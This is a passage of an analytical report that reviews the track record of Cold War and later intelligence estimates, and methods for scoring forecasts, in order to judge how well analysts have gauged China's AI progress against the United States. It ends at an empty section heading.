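From 1955 to 1957, National Intelligence Estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used to refuel other aircraft, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a review by Garthoff, a former CIA analyst.

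A group of CIA economists found the mistake by reading tail numbers in photographs, much as the wartime analysts had read serial numbers on tanks. They saw planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making Bisons in batches of five, whereas the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, an undated CIA paper, counted 65 to 85 heavy bombers of both Soviet types in service, against about 220 the agencies had projected for mid-1957.

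The official figures then came down in steps. In 1957, analysts expected the Soviets to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. In 1958, they expected 100 to 150, according to a White House aide's note, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. But the belief survived that the Soviets wanted about 500 weapons able to reach America. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts simply replaced the word "bombers" with "missiles".

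### The missile gap

Between 1954 and early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. By December the analysts thought the Soviets might have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

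The table shows how many ICBM launchers the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have on two dates. The figures come from Garthoff, Bird and Bird, a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the text of the last estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961). For August 1960, when the agencies could not agree, the main figure is the CIA's.

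| Estimate made in | Main figure, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main figure, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| **Actually deployed** | **4** | | **91** | |

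The June 1961 row is the most useful for judging nowcasts, because analysts were estimating the current number. Their estimate was 12 to 25 times too high. The Army and the Navy dissented and correctly put the number at "a few".

The agencies knew a good deal about the missile itself from radar, intercepted signals and U-2 spy plane photographs of the test range, but almost nothing about how many the Soviets were building. A panel of American missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had made only 15 by the time the panel met again in August. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had technical problems, while the Air Force thought the missile was already good enough to deploy.

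There was also no sign of construction. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million building workers. By April 1960 a joint group of analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. They had confirmed only one, the test range, and classed four others as possible. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review first written in 1968, estimators refused to conclude from the lack of evidence that the missiles did not exist. This was reasonable while the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. Flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2.

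Some analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. Kent, who ran the drafting of the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". But he thought the threat was too important for the agencies to stay silent.

Satellite photographs settled the argument over how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA satellite returned more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The pictures also showed that operational launch sites looked much like the ones at the test ranges, so analysts knew what to look for.

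A rough calculation shows why this settled the matter. Suppose the Soviets had 150 launchers in groups of eight, the size the estimators assumed for new complexes. They would have needed about 19 complexes, and photographs of half the likely areas should have shown nine or ten, but analysts had found only five confirmed or possible ones. If each complex had an even chance of appearing in the photographs, independently of the rest, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 3%.

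Other sources agreed. Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. In February 1959 Khrushchev had announced that ICBMs were in mass production, and CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. Analysts also worked out that a different, smaller missile had exploded on its launch pad in October 1960. They concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better model. The agencies had been right that the Soviets could build such missiles but wrong to assume they would deploy large numbers of them.

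The missile gap favoured the United States. It had its first ICBMs in service in September 1959 and never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. People who feared a Soviet lead were comparing the missiles the Soviets might build with those America planned to build.

Satellite pictures gave analysts accurate counts of existing launchers from then on, but their forecasts were wrong again. In October 1964 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, and the Air Force expected 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. Analysts had assumed the Soviets would stop once they could deter an attack. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says they failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. Accurate evidence of a rival's current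 capabilities may therefore reveal little about its plans.

### Programmes that outsiders underestimated

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to develop such weapons. American agencies suspected a violation, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found this explanation plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

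A biological weapons programme is much harder to see from above than a missile base. Its laboratories and fermenters look like those of a vaccine maker, and Biopreparat also made medicines. This makes Biopreparat the closest of these cases to a secret AI project inside an ordinary laboratory.

Analysts also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began that January, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary at the time, recalled in a 2002 speech that American analysts had told him Iraq was five to ten years from a bomb. Most estimates made after the war were that it had been one to three years away.

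One reason for the mistake was that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used for its first bomb and then largely abandoned as wasteful. Western analysts were looking mainly for purchases of gas centrifuges, a more modern technology that Iraq was also pursuing. Iraq could build much of the calutron equipment itself, so that work left fewer traces in foreign trade.

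### Iraq in 2003

Cheney cited the earlier mistake to argue that analysts were probably underestimating Iraq again. Two months later, in October 2002, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Most also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

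After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American-led investigators searched the country for more than a year. They found some old chemical shells, but no stockpiles and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

Much of the evidence on Iraq's weapons programmes was four years old by 2002, because United Nations inspectors had left the country at the end of 1998. Analysts assumed that the programmes had continued since then. The newer evidence was poor. An informant code-named Curveball had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Most agencies thought that a shipment of aluminium tubes was meant for centrifuges, although Energy Department specialists correctly thought that the tubes were for rockets. The agencies attributed the lack of better evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding its programmes, which it had shown before 1991.

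### China's first test and the cost of Soviet forces

In December 1960, American agencies expected China's first nuclear test in 1963, but allowed for any year from 1962 to 1964. China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, a year later than expected but within their range.

The last estimate before China's first nuclear test was less successful. In late August 1964, analysts judged from overhead photographs that a site in the western desert could be ready in about two months. They still expected the test after the end of the year, because they believed China did not have enough plutonium. The device exploded seven weeks later, and it used enriched uranium. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had paid more attention to the test site and warned publicly on 29 September that China might test soon.

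For years the CIA estimated that defence took 6–8% of Soviet national output. In 1976 it raised this to 11–13%, after new information showed that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than it had thought. Its count of tanks and missiles hardly changed. The higher costs meant that the Soviet arms industry was much less efficient than analysts had believed, but some American politicians treated the new figure as evidence of a military build-up.

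In 1983 the CIA also concluded that Soviet purchases of weapons had barely grown since about 1976, although it had previously reported steady increases. Nobody has established the true burden of defence on the Soviet economy, because prices there did not reflect costs. Analysts who estimate a Chinese laboratory's spending could make the same mistake. If they learned that a company had spent twice as much as they thought on a model they had already tested, the company would be less efficient than they had assumed, but the model's capabilities would be the same.

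### The size of the errors

| Case | Estimate and its date | Truth learned later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb | Mid-1953 (July 1948 to August 1949) | August 1949 | Almost 4 years too late |
| Soviet biological weapons | Violation suspected, scale unknown (1970s and 1980s) | Large programme from about 1974 | About 15 years to learn the scale |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Two sites on the target list (January 1991) | More than 20 sites | More than 10 times too low |
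| Soviet heavy bombers | 700–800 (1955 to 1957) | At most 150, plus 50 tankers | About 5 times too high |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | 140–200 (February 1960) | 4 | 35 to 50 times too high |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1970 | 400–700 (October 1964) | 1,371 | 2 to 3.4 times too low |
| Iraq's chemical weapons | 100–500 tonnes (October 2002) | No stockpile | No ratio possible |
| China's first test | 1963, or 1962 to 1964 (December 1960) | October 1964 | About 1 year too early, but within the range |
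| China's first test | After the end of 1964 (August 1964) | October 1964 | At least 11 weeks too late |
| Soviet military spending | 6–8% of output (before 1976) | 11–13% by the CIA's own revision | Nearly 2 times too low |

Errors in estimated quantities have mostly been larger than errors in estimated dates. A first bomb takes a minimum amount of time to build, and analysts can bound the date by watching earlier steps. But once a country can make a weapon, it may make anywhere from four to four hundred.

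### Projecting one's own path

In several of these cases, analysts filled gaps in the evidence with what their own side had done or would do. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging. American planners worried most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they expected the Soviets to build those first. The Soviets were at least as worried about American and allied forces in Europe. American analysts therefore overestimated Soviet intercontinental weapons and underestimated shorter-range ones. In the mid-1950s they expected the number of Soviet medium bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many. In February 1960 they expected 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets eventually had 709. They also expected the Soviets to refuel bombers in the air, as Americans did, and in 1954 forecast 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviets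 acquired only about 70.

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence on Soviet missiles as the Americans. Their estimates were closer to the truth on ICBMs, but poor on medium-range missiles for most of the period. Since the evidence was similar, most of the difference between the British and American estimates must have come from the analysts' assumptions.

Analysts can sometimes judge a rival by their own country's experience, as the 32 months from the first Soviet reactor to the first Soviet bomb show. This works better for physical steps that every country must take than for choices that a rival can make differently. An American analyst can reasonably assume that a Chinese laboratory needs a certain amount of compute for a training run of a given size. It is riskier to assume that the laboratory would then hold the model back for safety tests, or sell it, as an American company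 might.

### Worst-case hedging

Analysts of the 1950s often reported the worst plausible threat instead of the most likely one, because they thought an underestimate could lead to defeat in a war, while an overestimate would only waste some money. Garthoff argues that policymakers should have decided which error to risk, but that analysts sometimes made that choice themselves.

There is a sound calculation behind such caution. If each missing missile costs *u* and each surplus one costs *o*, the planning figure with the lowest expected cost is the one that has this probability of being high enough:

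*u* ÷ (*u* + *o*)

If underestimating does nine times as much harm as overestimating, planners should prepare for a number that they think has a 90% chance, or 9 ÷ (9 + 1), of being at least as large as the true one. That number is useful for deciding how many bomber bases to protect, but it is deliberately too high as an estimate of the enemy's forces, and readers who aren't told so will mistake it for the analysts' best guess.

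The bias also grows when analysts hedge more than once. Suppose an analyst estimates a missile force by multiplying the number of factories, the output of each and the share of missiles that go to combat units. If the three are independent and about equally uncertain, and the analyst picks a figure for each that has a 90% chance of being too high, the product has nearly a 99% chance of being too high. A policymaker who then adds a safety margin increases the bias further.

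Budget interests, as well as caution, influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles of its own, nearly always gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth on missiles, but their interests would have led them to low figures even if the Soviets had been building hundreds.

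Garthoff also points out that those who hedged assumed the rival's plans were fixed. After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The Soviet Union later built more than a thousand ICBMs, partly to match the American force. An overestimate can therefore help create the threat it describes. Overestimates can also lead to war, as one scholar in the roundtable on Houghton's book says of Iraq. By contrast, he argues, overrating Germany's atomic project in the Second World War did the Allies little harm.

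A nowcast of a rival's AI can overestimate in the same way if the analyst picks high figures for the rival's chips, algorithms and release delay. The analyst can avoid this by giving the most likely value and the range separately, and leaving the hedging to the decision-maker.

### What a new source changes

Several of the errors in these cases lasted for years and then mostly disappeared within months, when analysts gained a new source: satellites in 1961, a defector in 1989, and inspectors in Iraq in 1991 and 2003. More work on the old evidence had helped much less. In 1960 the CIA set up a task force of about 30 analysts to study Soviet missiles full time, and six months later its chief reported no major breakthroughs and expected none soon.

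New sources also changed how analysts read evidence they already had. The pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959 had been ambiguous, but after the satellite photographs most analysts agreed that it was a sign of technical trouble.

A model release has a similar effect in AI. Between releases, an analyst should expect the estimate to stay about as uncertain, however many job adverts and satellite images arrive, unless some of the evidence comes from a different kind of source.

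### Famous failures are a biased sample

These cases are well known because most of the estimates were wrong. Surprises lead to hearings, official inquiries and books, while accurate estimates get little attention, so this list makes intelligence agencies look worse than they are. Garthoff's review contains many less well-known results, including good early forecasts of when Soviet ICBMs would enter service and largely accurate counts of launchers from 1963. It also contains errors that caused no scandal, such as forecasts of Soviet aircraft carriers in the mid-1950s.

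The selection may distort the direction of the errors as well as their frequency. An unexpected bomb test makes news around the world, while a forecast of a bomb that is never built is forgotten, so the famous cases may include too many underestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, examined American estimates of sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated it or got it right, mainly for reasons of policy. Even this sample leaves out any false alarms about countries that never tried.

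## Hit rates and calibration of nuclear estimates

Measuring how often analysts are right requires scoring every judgement in a series of estimates by the same rule. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021, *International Organization*) does this for American estimates from 1957 to 1966 of which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the judgements that Miller could test were correct, but analysts did far worse in the first two years than later.

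### What counts as correct

The judgements come from National Intelligence Estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons. A typical one, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), covers the capabilities and intentions of non-communist countries "over the next decade". In the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, Miller counts a judgement as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the period, normally ten years, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it did not happen.

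Miller checked the judgements against Singh and Way's dataset of which countries pursued nuclear weapons, and when. Using Bleek's dataset instead lowers the share of correct judgements from 78% to 75%, so even decades later, the measured accuracy depends slightly on whose record is used.

Miller could test 199 judgements. About 55 others, roughly one in five of the total, were too vague to score because analysts had written only that a country "could" or "might" seek a bomb. The 199 are not all independent, because twenty concern Japan and another twenty West Germany. One wrong idea about Japan could therefore produce several errors.

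| Year of estimate | Testable judgements | Correct | Too vague to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 38.9% | 6 |
| 1958 | 25 | 56.0% | 8 |
| 1960 | 36 | 91.7% | 10 |
| 1961 | 32 | 81.3% | 7 |
| 1963 | 27 | 85.2% | 9 |
| 1964 and 1966 | 61 | 86.9% | 15 |

In 1957 and 1958, analysts overestimated how many countries would seek nuclear weapons. They predicted 32 times that a country would seek them and were right 14 times, or 43.8%. By Miller's counts, 21 of the analysts' 43 predictions were right. They would have been right about 25 times if they had always predicted that a country would not seek weapons.

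From 1960 to 1966, 84.3% of the predictions that a country would seek weapons were right. Analysts were right in 87% of cases overall, while predicting restraint every time would have been right in about 64%. Their errors were mostly false alarms in the first two years (18 false alarms and 4 misses) and mostly misses afterwards (8 false alarms and 13 misses).

### Scoring the probabilities

Forecasts of 55% and 100% count equally towards a hit rate if the event happens. Miller therefore also assigned numerical probabilities to 194 of the judgements. The table shows how often events happened at the most common probabilities. An event can be a country seeking nuclear weapons or staying without them.

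| Probability given | Happened, 1957–58 | Happened, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |

Over the whole period, 35 of the 45 events that analysts treated as certain happened (78%). The 75% forecasts from the 1960s came true 76% of the time, which is close to perfect calibration. The 75% forecasts from 1957 and 1958 came true only 35% of the time, so the predicted events usually did not happen.

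The Brier score summarizes the accuracy of forecasts in one number, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. A forecast made with certainty scores 1, the maximum, if it is wrong. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

On Miller's counts, the American estimates score 0.38 for 1957–58 and 0.12 for 1960–66, where lower is better. The 1957–58 estimates were worse than answering 50% to every question. Half of their total penalty came from eight events that analysts had treated as certain but that never happened.

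### Why the estimates improved

Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures, after testing several other explanations:

- **Easier countries.** Analysts wrongly credited seven countries, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, with nuclear ambitions at least twice in the 1950s, then judged the same seven much better in the 1960s. Comparing each country only with itself, accuracy rose by 43 percentage points.
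- **Political pressure and treaties.** President Kennedy cared more about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower had, but he took office in 1961, after the jump in accuracy. The first major treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, came in 1963.
- **New staff.** Eight of the thirteen members of Kent's supervising board in 1958 had also served in 1957, and the same was true in 1960. Accuracy rose from 56% to 92% between those two years.
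- **Satellites.** The new American satellites photographed nuclear sites mainly in countries other than those where the estimates improved. Of their nuclear targets, only China and Israel appear in estimates from both periods. Accuracy rose for China and fell for Israel.
- **Safer wording.** Analysts did not retreat into vagueness, since the share of untestable judgements was slightly higher in the 1950s.

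Differences in time frame explain a little of the improvement. Judgements with a time frame narrower than the standard ten years were about 34 points less likely to be correct, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated improvement from 40 points to 35.

The positive evidence for learning is weaker. Most of the gain came in countries that were American intelligence targets in 1958, where accuracy rose by 70 points, compared with 14 for the rest. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* also cites a 1960 "validity study" in which the CIA reviewed its 1958 estimate. But the target countries also had the worst early estimates, which left the most room to improve. Nearly all of the gain came between the 1958 and 1960 estimates, so anything else that changed in those two years could have contributed.

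The improvement did last. Miller scored a similar estimate from 1974 and found 89% of its judgements correct.

### Three countries' estimates of India and Argentina

American estimates alone can't show whether errors come from the analysts or from the difficulty of the target. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares how American, British and West German agencies judged the nuclear programs of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and decided to build an arsenal in 1989. Argentina never built a bomb and probably never meant to, but it began work on a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1978.

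The agencies clearly overestimated in only a minority of cases, mostly where analysts expected an arms race. In October 1964, days after China's first test, American analysts judged it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought India could have about a dozen by 1970, but no such arsenal appeared for another two decades. The same focus on China later led to the opposite error. Analysts failed to foresee India's 1974 test partly because they expected India to move only if China or Pakistan forced it to.

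International agreements helped analysts mainly when governments refused to sign them. Analysts could tell from India's rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. But they wrongly assumed that India would not use foreign-supplied technology for an explosion. It made the plutonium for its test in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

All three agencies usually described current capabilities accurately, and did better the more they knew about a country's facilities. West Germany collected far less intelligence than the United States, but its agency understood Argentina's capabilities well because German companies were building reactors there. Extra raw intelligence did not reliably improve estimates of intentions. Agencies also overlooked information they already had. An American review after India's 1974 test found that analysts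 had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to it.

Argentina's enrichment plant is a large exception on capabilities. None of the three agencies' available assessments mentioned it before Argentina's president announced it in 1983. In a 1985 paper, the CIA nonetheless claimed that it had known about the plant since 1981. A former Argentine official recalled that a camouflaged tour had fooled an American attaché.

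These cases also show that a scoring rule can reward an unhelpful estimate. In 1969 British analysts wrote that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was correct, but it left ministers less worried than they should have been. West Germany's agency reported facts on India with little analysis, and in Bollfrass's words allowed itself "little opportunity to be wrong".

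Bollfrass has also scored a wider set of Cold War estimates and reported the results on Good Authority, a political science website. American and British estimates were accurate well over 90% of the time, and those of continental European agencies about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Underestimates also outnumbered overestimates among Miller's errors from the 1960s, but only by 13 to 8. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts since the start of the Cold War and found most of them too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. The direction of the error seems to depend on the period, the forecaster and whether the scorer counts intentions or technical progress. An AI analyst therefore can't assume that intelligence estimates are usually too high or usually too low.

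### Other scored forecasts

A small Canadian unit has the best record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, with a Brier score of 0.074.

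To show where a score comes from, Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is highest when half of them do. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. The American figures below follow from Miller's counts, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

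| | American nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | American nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | Canadian forecasts, 2005–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Discrimination | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.182 |
| Calibration error | 0.188 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

The early American estimates were poorly calibrated and also did badly at telling which countries wanted a bomb. Perfect calibration alone would have halved their score to about 0.19.

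The Canadians' remaining fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct it afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The same correction would have made the American estimates of 1957–58 worse, because their 75% forecasts were already far too high. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

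A score also covers only the forecasts that can be scored. The Canadian reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. About 16% had no number, and a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so the exclusions don't explain the good result. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), could code 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts and again found them well calibrated but underconfident.

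Forecasts with vague wording can sometimes be scored. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, asked several people to read each report and say what probability its wording implied. Five readers of a sentence about outside influence on violence in Iraq gave figures from 70% to 85%, so the average was a fair reading. If readers disagree widely, the sentence carries little information. Specialists who had not seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. Readers put 34 events at about 80%, of which 28 occurred, and 15 at about 60%, of which 7 occurred. The specialists also had trouble, and one couldn't tell what a "major driver" of violence meant.

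Analysts' private judgements look much worse than their agencies' reports. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that they called 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement less certain. They were also overconfident about current facts, not just the future, which is a concern for nowcasts. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence.

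These were quick survey answers, whereas managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before anyone outside saw them. That review probably accounts for some of the difference, though the questions differed too. Few agencies could say how their accuracy compares, because most do not track it, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

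### What carries over to AI

Most of these judgements concern whether a government wants a nuclear weapon or will get one within ten years. An AI nowcast estimates how good a technology is this month, so an analyst can't use Miller's 80% or the Canadians' 94% as the expected accuracy of a statement about DeepSeek.

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would field new weapons are a closer match. Around 1969, the CIA's Abbot Smith defended the agencies' record with a list of such forecasts in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, which the table draws on.

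| Soviet system | Forecast made | Expected | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950 | 1952 | 1954 |
| Hydrogen bomb test | March 1953 | Possible by mid-1955 | August 1953 |
| Intercontinental missile | October 1954 | About 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 |
| Satellite | December 1955 | Possible by 1958 | October 1957 |
| Missile defence | 1959 | 1963 to 1966 | 1968 |
| Submarine missile with a range of about 1,000 nautical miles | 1965 | 1967 or 1968 | 1968 |

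Smith chose the examples and had helped to write such estimates, so the list probably makes them look more accurate than they were. Even so, several dates are wrong by two or three years. Errors of that size were tolerable for weapons that took a decade to build and stayed in service for longer. In AI, the measured gap between the two countries is well under a year, so the same error would leave an analyst unable to say who was ahead.

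Bollfrass found that agencies usually described current capabilities accurately, which is more encouraging for nowcasts. But this finding applies best to facilities that outsiders could see or that foreign companies had helped to build. Secret enrichment plants are a better comparison for an unreleased model, and the agencies failed in those cases.

Smith doubted that an overall hit rate meant much, because the agencies' estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements and most were too easy to deserve credit. A score for AI analysts would have the same problem, since anyone can correctly predict that OpenAI will have a better model next year. A useful score needs to compare analysts' estimates with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that the gap measured at the last release has not changed.

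The scoring methods transfer well to AI, and AI analysts could get feedback much faster than Miller's did because new models appear every few months. For example, they could give a 70% chance that a Chinese developer will release a model scoring at least 1,000 points on CAISI's scale by a given date. But they could score an estimate of what a laboratory already had on 1 December only if the company later disclosed when the model first worked, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

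## How past estimates of China's AI position turned out

Analysts can check past claims about China's AI much sooner than claims about secret weapons, because most of the models were released and tested. Epoch AI's capability index covers models from 2023 onwards, so they can compare a statement from December 2023 with the scores of the models available that month.

Forecasting platforms took up the subject early but produced few forecasts that can be checked against what happened. INFER's *Who is winning the AI race* (2022) announced a set of questions for volunteer forecasters on research, talent and technology, almost seven months before the release of ChatGPT. It noted that China led the world in AI publications and patents but did not estimate the gap between the two countries' best models. Estimates of that gap came from officials, executives, scholars and journalists.

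### Two meanings of "two years behind"

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nearly all published gaps are backward-looking, since a forward-looking gap is a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed.

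Both gaps are now known for claims that are a few years old. On 2 December 2023, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI. Its score of 117.3 was level with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.6), the model behind ChatGPT, which was a year old, so the backward gap was 12 months. The best American score at the time was GPT-4's 125.8. DeepSeek-V2 came level with it on 7 May 2024, with 125.5, so the forward gap was five months.

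### Eight claims and the later scores

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the United States three years or more ahead after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts the earlier gap at "up to five years". Neither article names the experts, and people may well exaggerate an old estimate when they recall it after a surprise.

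The first signed claim is in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), who had heard from Chinese researchers that the country's language models were two or three years behind, perhaps more. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, gave a similar figure in a December 2023 speech (Breaking Defense, *‘Game on’: Raimondo calls for beefing up tech export controls*, 2023). Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, did the same on a podcast in April 2024 (Le, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, 2024). That July, a Fortune columnist agreed with Tsai after attending an AI conference in Shanghai (Fortune, 2024).

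By spring 2026, estimates of China's lag were usually given in months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* describes a general view that China was six to 12 months behind, but declares that view out of date after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

In the table, the backward gap is the age of the newest leading American model that the best Chinese model had matched to within a point on Epoch AI's index. The forward gap is the time until a Chinese model matched the American leader of that date.

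| Date | Claim | Backward gap | Forward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Unnamed experts: "three years or more" | No Chinese score | 11 months |
| June 2023 | Toner and colleagues: "at least two or three years behind" | No usable score | 11 months |
| 2 December 2023 | Raimondo: "a couple of years ahead of China" | 12 months | 5 months |
| 3 April 2024 | Tsai: "possibly two years behind" | 16 months | 5 to 6 months |
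| 13 July 2024 | Fortune: "at least two years behind" | 16 months | 5 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI: about eight months | 9 months | Not yet known |
| Early July 2026 | General view: "six to 12 months" | 4 to 5 months once Kimi K3 was out | Not yet known |
| Mid-July 2026 | Axios: level with the frontier of "just weeks ago" | 4 to 5 months | Not yet known |

The measured gaps are rough, especially the early ones. DeepSeek-V2's score has an interval from 118.2 to 128.3, about ten points wide, and models without step-by-step reasoning gained only about six points a year, according to Epoch AI, so an error of several months in either column is quite possible. The index also has no score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. If the target is the April 2024 version, which scored 127.2 points, the forward gap for Raimondo's claim grows from five months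 to nearly ten.

The claims from 2023 and 2024 underestimated the level of Chinese models, but not absurdly. Tsai's estimate of a two-year gap was eight months too long, which is within the error of the index. Many listeners probably took the claims as forecasts of how long China would need to catch up, and as forecasts they were two to five times too long.

In a June 2023 essay, Toner and colleagues told Americans not to fear an imminent Chinese surge, and cited the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s as a warning against overrating a rival. Chinese models then improved faster than the essay had led readers to expect. Its evidence was sound but concerned established institutions. The Beijing Academy of AI had inflated the size of its WuDao 2.0 model, and Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded answers. When the essay appeared, Moonshot was two months old and DeepSeek did not yet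 exist as a company.

That November, L-Squared and Zhang made the first serious attempt to check the claim by using the models. *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test* compared three Chinese chatbots with GPT-4 on ten office tasks, such as editing, summarising and finding information online. GPT-4 was better at editing English, but Moonshot's Kimi was about as good at summarising, brainstorming and writing Chinese. They concluded that the gap for such work was "not that big" and doubted that it was years. But they called their method "far from rigorous", and a Chinese leaderboard put Kimi 17 points behind GPT-4. Ten easy tasks can't separate two good models, so the test probably made Kimi look better than it was. Still, two weeks of using the models gave a better idea of where things were heading than expert opinion did.

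### What the speakers wanted

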